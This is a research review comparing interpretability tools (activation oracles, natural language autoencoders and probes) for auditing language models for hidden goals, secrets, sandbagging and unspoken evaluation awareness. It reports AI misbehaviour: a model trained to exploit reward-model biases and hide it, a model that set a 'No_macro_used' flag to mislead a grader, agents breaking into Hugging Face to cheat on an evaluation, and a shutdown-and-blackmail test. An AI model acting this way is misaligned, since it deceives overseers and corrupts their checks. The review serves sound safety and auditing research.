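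A fairer baseline would have the same training as the oracle but receive the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained one early in their project. The baseline is a copy of the target model, so it can compute much the same activations as it reads. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the experiment to treat the result as strong evidence. Their benchmark does test whether an oracle's answers change when the words are the same but the earlier context differs.

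### Facts that the text does not contain

Another way to rule out text inversion is to ask about facts that appear nowhere in the text. Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset to do this, and Karvonen and colleagues later based their invented-biography test on it. The target model learns six facts about each invented person, such as a country and a favourite drink, and the explainer has to recover them from activations on a prompt that does not state them. An explainer that has never seen the biographies should get the answer right only by reading what the target model has learned, or by guessing.

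An explainer that recovers a person's name can use it to guess other facts about them. Someone called Ahmed Hassan, for example, is more likely to come from Egypt than from Italy. Li and colleagues therefore made three versions of the dataset. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | How the attributes relate to the names | Text-only model | LatentQA decoder |
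|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | culturally plausible | 15% | 33% |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | reassigned at random | 1% | 3.5% |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | made-up people and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The text-only model's scores are probably too low, because only its first 20 tokens counted and it often hadn't reached an answer by then. The change in the decoder's accuracy between versions matters more. It fell from 33% to 3.5% when the names no longer gave clues to the answers, although the target model had learned the shuffled facts. When the decoder received that model's activations, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had been taught.

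In a further experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the setup by teaching the made-up facts to the decoder and giving it activations from a target model that had never learned them. A decoder that only reported what the target had learned would do no better than chance. The actual decoder was right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. Each attribute had up to ten possible values, so guessing could account for 10% or more, but probably not 27%. The decoder must often have recognised the name and supplied the facts from its own training.

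The linear probe in this study was 25% accurate, which was no better than the decoder, but unlike the decoder it contained no biographical knowledge of its own. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to think the probe's correct answers were more likely to come from the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues obtained their better results on a reconstruction of the shuffled version because the original was not public. Their oracles were never trained on activations from the fine-tuned models, so they could not have learned the new facts in training. The 14% result for open models compares with about 5% for untrained copies of the same models. The 35% result for Claude Haiku 3.5 hardly depended on the oracle's training data mixture.

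Some of these answers are probably lucky guesses. An oracle that names a popular sport for everyone will sometimes be right, and Li and colleagues suspected that an untrained method had scored well on sports and board games this way. But the fine-tuned models were also a difficult target, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing. On those yes-or-no questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the fine-tuned models themselves, which would be hard to explain if the oracles only recovered a name and guessed. The results suggest that broader training taught the oracles to read some facts from activations, though not reliably.

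Natural language autoencoders provide a cleaner demonstration. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied each original model's verbalizer, with no further training, to every token of the conversations.

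All three copies received the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The copy's own secret appeared in the descriptions at 12 to 25% of these token positions, while one of the other two words appeared at no more than 2.8%. Torrielli and colleagues point out that the same text produced three different answers, which text inversion cannot do. The verbalizer's knowledge cannot explain the difference either, because the same verbalizer read all three copies.

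The secret may still have been unusually prominent, because narrow training can leave a trace of the secret word in nearly all of a model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues suspect this is why oracles do so well on model organisms. An ordinary model's uncertainty about one step of a problem is probably a much fainter signal, and the oracle mostly failed on questions of that kind.

### Probes can also rely on the text

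A linear probe has no general knowledge to draw on, but it can easily learn which words tend to accompany a label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this on probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Some of the text reveals the behaviour, such as instructions for it in the system prompt or mentions of it in written reasoning. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

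Another test used model organisms trained to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. The probes' AUC for bias was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Filtering is already standard when researchers test monitors that read only a model's output, so a probe tested without it has an unfair advantage over those monitors.

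The loss of words may explain only part of the fall. The tokens that mention a behaviour may also be where the model represents it most strongly, so removing them would then remove that information too. The model organisms avoid this problem, but they are different models from the ones in the unfiltered tests, so their extra training may explain part of the gap.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme case. Its probes for malicious intent had an AUC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. The probes then usually scored harmless prompts above malicious ones. They clearly depended on those words, but the reversal suggests that something still distinguished the two groups, so the low AUC doesn't show that the activations contain no information about intent.

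A prompt's format can mislead a probe as much as its vocabulary can. Benchmark questions tend to have a distinctive layout, so a probe trained on benchmarks to detect evaluation awareness can succeed by detecting the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies the format and purpose of prompts independently, and finds that probes respond overwhelmingly to format and do not generalise to free-text prompts.

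Probes do not always need clues in the nearby text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors did well on models that denied having a hidden goal, where a true denial and a false one can have the same wording. People who train probes can also choose examples in which both classes use the same words and format, so that the probe has to find some other difference. This is harder to do for a general explainer.

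### When reading the text is harmless

For some purposes it doesn't matter that a tool relies on the text. Whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack depends largely on the message itself, so a probe that recognises such requests from their wording does the job of a text classifier with less computation. But the probe may miss requests that are worded differently. Attacks disguised as stories, for example, often got past Google's probe.

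Text inversion can also be harmless when the question is about the activation itself. A researcher may want to know whether a model still has an instruction available at a particular token, thousands of words after it appeared. The researcher can answer this by using an oracle to recover the instruction from the activation, but not by reading the transcript. Bauer and colleagues similarly argue that even if their text-only alternative matched the oracle on every task, the oracle would still be useful for finding out what a given activation contains and for auditing different models, though it would have no advantage as a monitor.

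Some cases are hard to classify. Karvonen and colleagues tested models that receive a secret instruction in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The models follow the instruction without revealing it. Their oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The target model had decoded the instruction, and the oracle may have read the decoded version from its activations. But the oracle is also a capable language model, and it could in principle have recovered the coded string and decoded it itself. The difference matters to a researcher studying whether the target model understood the instruction, but not to someone who only wants to know what the instruction was.

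Relying on the nearby text is a serious flaw in a tool meant to detect what the model leaves out of its output, such as that it is lying or suspects it is being tested. Such a tool will work only while the model mentions these things, but an investigator needs it most when the model doesn't mention them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that natural language autoencoders have an advantage over asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. When asked, the model can go back over the whole conversation and combine clues that it had not combined at the time. The verbalizer receives a single activation, so it has less material from which to draw new conclusions. But a single activation can still contain enough of the text for a good guess. The argument is most convincing when the tool's answer differs between models that have read the same words, as it did with the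 three secret words.

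## What open-ended questions find in model audits

A developer who audits a model often doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A linear probe can't help at that stage, because nobody has named a property to train it on. Even a library of a thousand probes would cover only properties somebody had already thought of. The alternatives to an explainer at this stage are other ways of searching without a fixed target, such as questioning the model, looking through its training data and inspecting its sparse autoencoder features.

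Researchers compare these tools in auditing games, in which one team trains a model organism with a hidden property and an auditor, often an AI agent, tries to identify the property. The team knows the answer, so it can count how often each tool leads the auditor to it. Games differ in how open-ended the auditor's questions are. An auditor who asks "What is the secret word?" already knows there is one, while an auditor who asks for a description of an activation assumes almost nothing.

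### Secrets and fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues ran four audits with activation oracles. Three of the audits used models from an earlier study of secret-keeping. That study had measured how well an agent could extract the secrets with five tools that use the model's internals and five black-box tools, and had hand-tuned a procedure of one to four steps for each kind of secret. The oracle received activations and a single question.

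| What the auditor had to find | Best earlier tool using internals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word (20 models, one word each) | logit lens | oracle 21%, earlier tool 4% |
| A coded instruction in the prompt | logit lens | oracle 59%, earlier tool 52% |
| The user's gender, which the model acts on but denies knowing | sparse autoencoder | oracle higher |
| The subject of a model's fine-tuning | activation difference lens | both about 2 out of 5 |

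For all three secrets, the best black-box method was to start a message in the user's place with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it. This probably works because training taught the model to guard the secret in its own replies, but not in text it attributes to the user. The oracle, which needs access to the model's activations, did better than this method on only two of the three secrets.

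The gender result is also less stable than the others. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions scored 91% with the best learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) but 65% with the second-best. Guessing would score about 50%, because there are only two possible answers. Adding the other training data made the oracle much less sensitive to the learning rate.

The fourth audit is closer to real discovery. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They gave each model and its original version the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then gave the oracle the differences for the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent received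 ten of the oracle's answers, could also question both models, and then guessed what the fine-tuning was about. Another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

A score of 2 means the agent roughly identified the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was harmful. Karvonen and colleagues think 2 may be close to the maximum, because the ordinary chat had removed nearly all misbehaviour outside the chosen subject. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a noticeable rate (18%). But their grading scheme gives at least a 3 to an agent that names the subject and hints that something is off about the fine-tuning. The models still gave bad advice within their subject, so an agent that asked for advice on that subject could have scored higher.

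This audit compared the oracle with a second method, which is to steer the model with the activation difference and read the resulting text. Finding the right steering strength takes about 100 trial runs, while the oracle needed no tuning. Both methods did slightly better than an agent that could only question the models.

### A hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders in a harder auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score replies during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and replies lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases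 and to hide that it was doing so.

The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the odd habits, not just list them. A winning report had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

According to Anthropic, an auditor without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the reply, and found a description of the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic data had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. In earlier research, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder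 only when its training data included the invented documents.

Text search was the best simple alternative to the autoencoder. Auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. The autoencoder didn't help them further. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and looked mainly there. The autoencoder raised their success rate. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found in any condition, so it mainly helped them connect a habit with the motive.

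Several choices made the game easier than auditing an unfamiliar model. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the layer where earlier research had found the model's representation of reward-model bias, and autoencoders for a later layer did not produce the relevant terms. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to guess a layer or train several autoencoders.

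The verbalizer also started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper, and it may sometimes have drawn the idea from them. This would still help an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model, but it would not show that the suspect model was using the idea when it wrote the recipe. The motive also had a name in the invented documents. A motive that arose by accident in ordinary training might have no convenient phrase for a verbalizer to produce.

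The grading favoured the autoencoder in one respect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause crediting it and adjusted the scheme until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports. The change is reasonable because an auditor without training data has no other direct evidence. But it means a few well-chosen words in a description can determine whether a report wins.

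Even with these advantages, the auditor failed about six times out of seven. It could run the audit ten times. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72 to 80% with the autoencoder and at most 26% without it. The real chances are probably lower because the runs share the same tools and auditor, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

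### Faults in real models

Auditing games can measure a success rate, but only for finding something that researchers planted in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude models before release, when nobody knew in advance what there was to find.

The most useful case is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one example, where it answered in Russian, the descriptions referred to the user as Russian before the message had mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the descriptions from five conversations that had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly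 ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not produce this pattern.

According to the descriptions, the model seemed strongly focused on inferring the user's "real" language. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The researchers later found such examples, which is good evidence for the explanation, although proof would require retraining the model without them. An engineer might also have thought to search for English prompts with foreign replies from the behaviour alone, but the descriptions added a possible reason for the behaviour and a more specific idea of what to look for.

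In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's 492.

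The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports this conclusion much less than it supports their account of where 491 came from. The conclusion depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception, which is weak evidence because descriptions cover only part of an activation.

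A training task for Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying example. The instructions prohibited macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Its written output did not mention a grader, but the descriptions mentioned one and presented the line as a way to mislead it. This reading is plausible because the line has no obvious purpose in an honest program. A careful human reviewer might also have found the line suspicious.

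These cases show that an explainer can lead investigators to a specific cause. They don't give a success rate, because a few chosen examples leave out the times when a description was unhelpful or misleading.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

The largest study on real models concerns whether Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair was about to shut it down. The model chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

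To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of the audited model's transcripts and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. A language model then checked every description for signs that the audited model believed it was being evaluated. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions, and the language model's grades matched theirs on 97% of them. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed these signs.

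This rule makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the measure would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The researchers therefore treat roughly 5% as noise. Their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations on its website.

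Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moves when the belief should. Comparing evaluations with real use was one check. They made two others:

- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the falls were within the margin of error.
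- They steered the model with a direction calculated from prompts that stated it was undergoing testing. On six evaluations, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

The comparison with real use and the rewriting both change the text, so neither rules out that the verbalizer identified a benchmark from its wording. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, since some descriptions mentioned it by name and the verbalizer is a version of Claude that may be familiar with it.

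Steering is the better check because it leaves the prompt unchanged. When the researchers added the direction, they put the idea of a test into the activations, so it is not surprising that the autoencoder found it. Subtracting the direction was more informative because it reduced the awareness that the autoencoder had found in the unsteered model. This suggests that the original descriptions depended at least partly on the model's representation of being tested. The model organism of Donnelly and colleagues, which marks its replies when it recognises a test, could provide a more direct check.

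The measure can also miss obvious awareness. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. Sampling only 50 tokens from each reply of several thousand was part of the problem, but even the tokens next to a written remark about testing often had descriptions that didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing one set of prompts with another. They add that a linear probe might pass the same three checks. Probes become a viable alternative again once someone has identified evaluation awareness as the thing to look for.

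### How the training of the hidden trait affects the result

Every auditing game depends on how its model organism was trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

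Six of the methods add the quirk to a finished model, as is usual for model organisms. They train it on example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse replies, each with and without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh, more realistic method alters some of the reply pairs that the model's developers had used to train it, so that the quirk develops along with the model's ordinary behaviour.

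Szablewski and colleagues also passed each quirk on by training a fresh model from a different family on the first model's replies. They then gave an activation oracle the activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% |
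| Direct training, realistic method only | 10.8% |
| From another model's replies, average | 16.3% |
| From a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| From a model trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| From a model trained on pairs of replies | 5.6% |

Models that behaved almost identically could therefore be easy or very hard for the oracle to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training uses stylistically unnatural data, which leaves a conspicuous trace. A model trained on another model's ordinary replies acquires the quirk without that trace.

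Mixing in unrelated text, a common precaution against such traces, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Changing the order of the training examples had hardly any effect, so the large differences between methods are unlikely to come from random variation in training.

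The oracle also did better when given the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but an outside auditor may not. A trait already present in the original model would also not appear in the difference.

These results make it risky to generalise from the secret-word models of Karvonen and colleagues, which were all made with the same recipe. A trait that arises during normal training might be much harder to find than a secret word. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* used very small models and did not test natural language autoencoders, so the size of the effect on larger models and on these autoencoders is unknown.

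Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder trained only on single activations can describe the difference between two models. They began with word analogies. For example, Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, so they added the activations for "Greece" and "Baghdad", subtracted the one for "Athens", and checked whether the description mentioned Iraq. Across many analogies and four open models, the description contained the right word 80 to 87% of the time. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

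The description of "Baghdad" might contain "Iraq" without any arithmetic, so an analogy could succeed for the wrong reason. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only analogies where the description of the third word alone never contained the answer, and the success rate was still 77 to 82%.

The researchers then tested models with a secret word, 20 for each of the four open models, by subtracting the original model's activations from theirs. For most of these models, the descriptions of the difference contained the secret word. Further training on activation differences improved the results, including on models not used in that training.

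The most informative tokens came before the user's message. Activations there depend only on the standing instructions and the formatting, so an auditor could look for a secret before the model produces any output, without having to find a question that triggers the model's internal representation of it.

Matches with a secret word also need a control for false positives. If a common word such as "moon" turned up by accident in 5% of descriptions, an auditor who sampled four descriptions and accepted a match in any of them would get a false match 19% of the time. The earlier experiment by Torrielli and colleagues suggests that such accidents are uncommon, since the descriptions named another model's secret far less often than the model's own.

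Autoencoders were less successful on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, on these models, autoencoders did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

### Agreement sampling

An auditor who doesn't know the answer needs a way to decide which of an explainer's guesses deserve attention. Bauer and colleagues recommend consensus sampling, in which the auditor asks an oracle the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and keeps an answer only if enough of the attempts agree.

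In the secret-word game, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time across all items when given a single activation as input. On the 19.4% of items where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, it was right 94.3% of the time.

For 1,000 items, the auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them right and 11 wrong. Without the filter, the auditor would have 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. Agreement sampling therefore removes about 98% of the wrong answers, but it also removes about 61% of the right ones and takes ten times as much computation. This is often worthwhile in an audit, where each wrong lead can take hours to investigate. If the audit has only one secret to find, though, the filter has a good chance of discarding it.

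Agreement shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right, so repeated sampling could let through consistent errors. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, for example, were often confident in the wrong secret word. The 94.3% figure is also specific to this game. An auditor of an unfamiliar model cannot calculate the precision at a given threshold, because that requires known answers.

Checking whether answers agree is easiest when each answer is one word. With full sentences, someone has to decide whether "the model doubts its arithmetic" agrees with "the model is checking a calculation", and vague answers will agree more easily than specific ones. Users of natural language autoencoders make a similar check when they give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

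### Explainers propose, probes monitor

Many researchers now think the tools suit different stages of the same work. An explainer helps an investigator form a hypothesis about a small number of transcripts. The investigator then tests it with other methods, and if it holds up, a probe can look for the hypothesized property in all of a model's traffic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using autoencoders to generate hypotheses and then confirming them by other means. They also suggest that probes could run throughout a model's training, where explainers would need too much computation.

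Bauer and colleagues likewise think oracles are best for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer partway through a problem. They expect oracles to be especially valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. They concede that in many other settings, a person can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

Goodfire's probes for detecting cheating for reward belong to the monitoring stage because they work in real time. The company's researchers cite an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. An investigation afterwards may explain such an attack, but only continuous monitoring could help stop one. Developers already knew that models cheat for reward, so they could build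 these probes without getting the idea from an explainer.

Turning a hypothesis into a probe currently requires labelled examples. If an autoencoder's description suggests that a model has mistaken a user's nationality, an investigator must collect examples where the model has and has not made that mistake. The autoencoder's descriptions could supply the labels, but the probe would then learn to reproduce their errors. For future work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose training the reconstructor to turn a written description directly into a probe. An investigator could then monitor for a suspected property by describing it, without labelled training examples, but would still need a labelled test set to measure how well the probe worked.

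The need for both kinds of work is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Another reason is the growing number of incidents in which investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

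## How to compare the methods fairly

An experiment can unintentionally favour a probe or an explainer because the two tools have such different requirements. Even explainers are hard to compare with one another. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, a blog post on methods that turn activations into words, points out that each method has its own objective, input and training data, and reports that none was consistent across tasks. Researchers can give a probe and an explainer the same resources and measure the differences that remain.

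### What to hold equal

| Condition | Typical mismatch | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The probe gets thousands and the explainer gets none | Probe |
| Tuning | One side tries more prompts, layers or settings, or picks its best version on the test data | The side with more tries |
| Thresholds | The probe has a tuned threshold and the explainer must answer "yes" or "no" | Probe |
| Tokens and layers | One side reads the whole text and the other reads one token | The side that reads more |
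| Computing cost | The comparison leaves out the cost of each use | Explainer |
| Text-only baseline | Nobody checks what a reader of the text could answer | Both, but mainly the explainer |

Probes can get far more labelled examples than the language-model tools they are compared with. Ivanova and colleagues trained their probes on 46,160 passages to predict the end of a model's reasoning, while their language-model monitors saw a handful of examples at most. Researchers can also use labels to choose the wording of an explainer's question, set a threshold or train the explainer further, and all of these uses should count towards its label budget. Someone who tries twenty wordings on 200 labelled examples and reports the best one hasn't shown what the explainer can do without labels.

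Unequal tuning is a less obvious source of unfairness. Ivanova and colleagues ran 50 trials to choose each probe's settings and tried 99 thresholds on validation data, but on the end-of-reasoning task they tried only several versions of the monitors' prompt. More work on the prompts would probably not have closed the whole gap, because in the later conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, monitors with optimised prompts still often did no better than chance. Donnelly and colleagues did the opposite, trying more versions of the oracle and the Jacobian lens than of the probe.

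Probes need tuning as well. EleutherAI, a research group, compared probes that average over all tokens with probes that read only the last one. Averaging did better on one collection of datasets and worse on another. A researcher who fixed either approach in advance could make probes look strong or weak by choosing the datasets.

The methods also have to get the same number of attempts. When Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, they followed earlier practice by inserting each activation at every layer in turn and counting the result as correct if any output contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so Patchscopes got 32 attempts at each question, while the LatentQA decoder got one. Patchscopes averaged 38% under this rule, but 12% when the researchers took the activation from a single layer and inserted it at a single layer.

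*GateWatch* (2026), which monitors a model with logical rules built from sparse autoencoder features, shows how methods can have unequal access to activations. Its most capable version reads every token at all 42 layers, but the probes it is compared with read only the last token at layer 20. The paper therefore includes a separate test with matched access, and only that test can show whether the rules themselves help. Ideally, an experimenter should report both results, because a tool that can make good use of more activations has a real advantage.

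A fair comparison counts both computation and human labour, because the probe's main strength is that it needs little computation and the explainer's is that it saves human labour. Labelling 1,000 examples to train a probe takes a person about 17 hours at a minute each, and each new question requires another 1,000 labels.

A text-only baseline should also include asking the model for its reasons, because a tool can otherwise get credit for information that the model would have given if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely, and a third learned no explanation.

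Every method used the same ten inputs and the model's decisions on them, and most also used extra information about those inputs, such as an interpretability tool's output. One language model then wrote a rule, and another applied it to 90 new inputs. When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting them for a reason worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision added 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve results. An experiment with only truthful models and no prompting baseline could therefore have made a tool seem to uncover rules that the models would have stated if asked.

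Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the tool's output adds about the model's decision when the evaluator already has the ten examples, any explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the output only repeats what the evaluator can already read, I is zero and the tool can't raise that accuracy. This limit applies to an ideal evaluator, so a real one might still benefit if the output repeats something it overlooked in the text.

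### What the existing benchmarks measure

AObench, the benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built for activation oracles, has eleven tasks:

- Five require the oracle to recover something specific: a secret word, the persona in the model's instructions, a number in an equation, a missing fact whose absence the model hasn't noticed, or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning.
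- Two require it to detect a state, namely sycophancy or an approaching change of mind.
- Three check the quality of its descriptions: whether they are specific, whether they contain invented details, and whether they get the subject of the problem right.
- One checks whether its answers depend on more than the words at the tokens it reads.

The quality checks address a common complaint about oracles. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a Claude Opus judge classified 49.4% of the original oracle's answers as vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, when the model was working out how many ways plates can go around a table, the oracle said it was arranging the letters of "BANANA". A benchmark has to score both vagueness and errors, because an oracle can avoid errors by always answering that the model is uncertain about its calculations.

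For the sensitivity test, the experimenters take activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relied only on those tokens would fail. But an oracle could pass by giving answers that are different but wrong, or by recovering the earlier text, which differs between the contexts. A stricter version would shuffle the answers and have a judge match each to its context, where guessing between two contexts would be right half the time.

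Bauer and colleagues' improved training raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435. The combined score for avoiding invented and mistaken content reached 84.6%, but the specificity score rose from 0.076 to only 0.205. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team also used AObench to compare layers and settings. Still, they show that the benchmark can detect progress, and scores improved on most of the tasks.

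Its weakest point is its reliance on language models to grade open-ended answers. Bauer and colleagues warn that these judges are noisy and that several scores depend on how the question is phrased. When they tried to train the oracle further using a judge's verdicts, they found it hard to get the judge to distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. This noise matters less when using the same judge to compare two versions of an oracle, as in the team's published results, than when comparing an oracle with a probe. Tasks with fixed answers, such as the sycophancy task, are more useful for that second comparison.

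Ivanova and colleagues designed their reasoning tasks around fixed answers. They say a good task should be objective, nontrivial, tractable and free of confounders (features that correlate with the label but aren't what the task is meant to test).

A task is objective if someone else could regenerate nearly the same labels. Suppose a model's reasoning would end soon in 60% of continuations from a given point. Two researchers who each sampled one continuation would disagree about the label 48% of the time. Ivanova and colleagues require 45 of 50 continuations to agree, which almost always excludes such a case. The remaining labels are reliable, but the test is easier than real use, where a monitor also has to handle borderline cases. Resampling takes a lot of compute, so they used it only for the validation and test sets of this task and labelled the training passages by their distance from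 the actual end of the reasoning.

The researchers consider a task nontrivial mainly if a language model can't solve it on unfamiliar data by reading the text. This is a sensible way to find tasks that need new tools, but trained classifiers beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks partly because the researchers preferred tasks on which monitors fall short. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often probes would win on tasks chosen at random.

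Showing that a task is tractable is harder. Nearly every method was close to chance at recognising an unusual answer, which could mean either that the tools are weak or that the activations lack the information. A single success would show that the information is there, even if it came from a probe trained on far more labels than would be practical to collect.

Researchers often find confounders only after a first attempt. In the original version of the task with a Stanford professor's hint, the professor was sometimes wrong. Monitors reached AUCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly, so the researchers changed the hint to always point to the right answer. Hiding part of the text can instead give probes an unfair advantage, because a probe can recover the hidden words from later activations and a monitor cannot.

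Open-ended answers are also hard to score. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied an agent that works out what individual components of a network do. This task differs from describing activations but raises many of the same problems. They scored the agent against published human explanations, some of which were doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples.

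Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could also reproduce the published analysis of one task without running any experiments, although its output during the work never mentioned recognising the task. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of recalling the analysis too. Model organisms can have the same problem, because once their secrets are on the internet, later explainers and judges may learn them in training.

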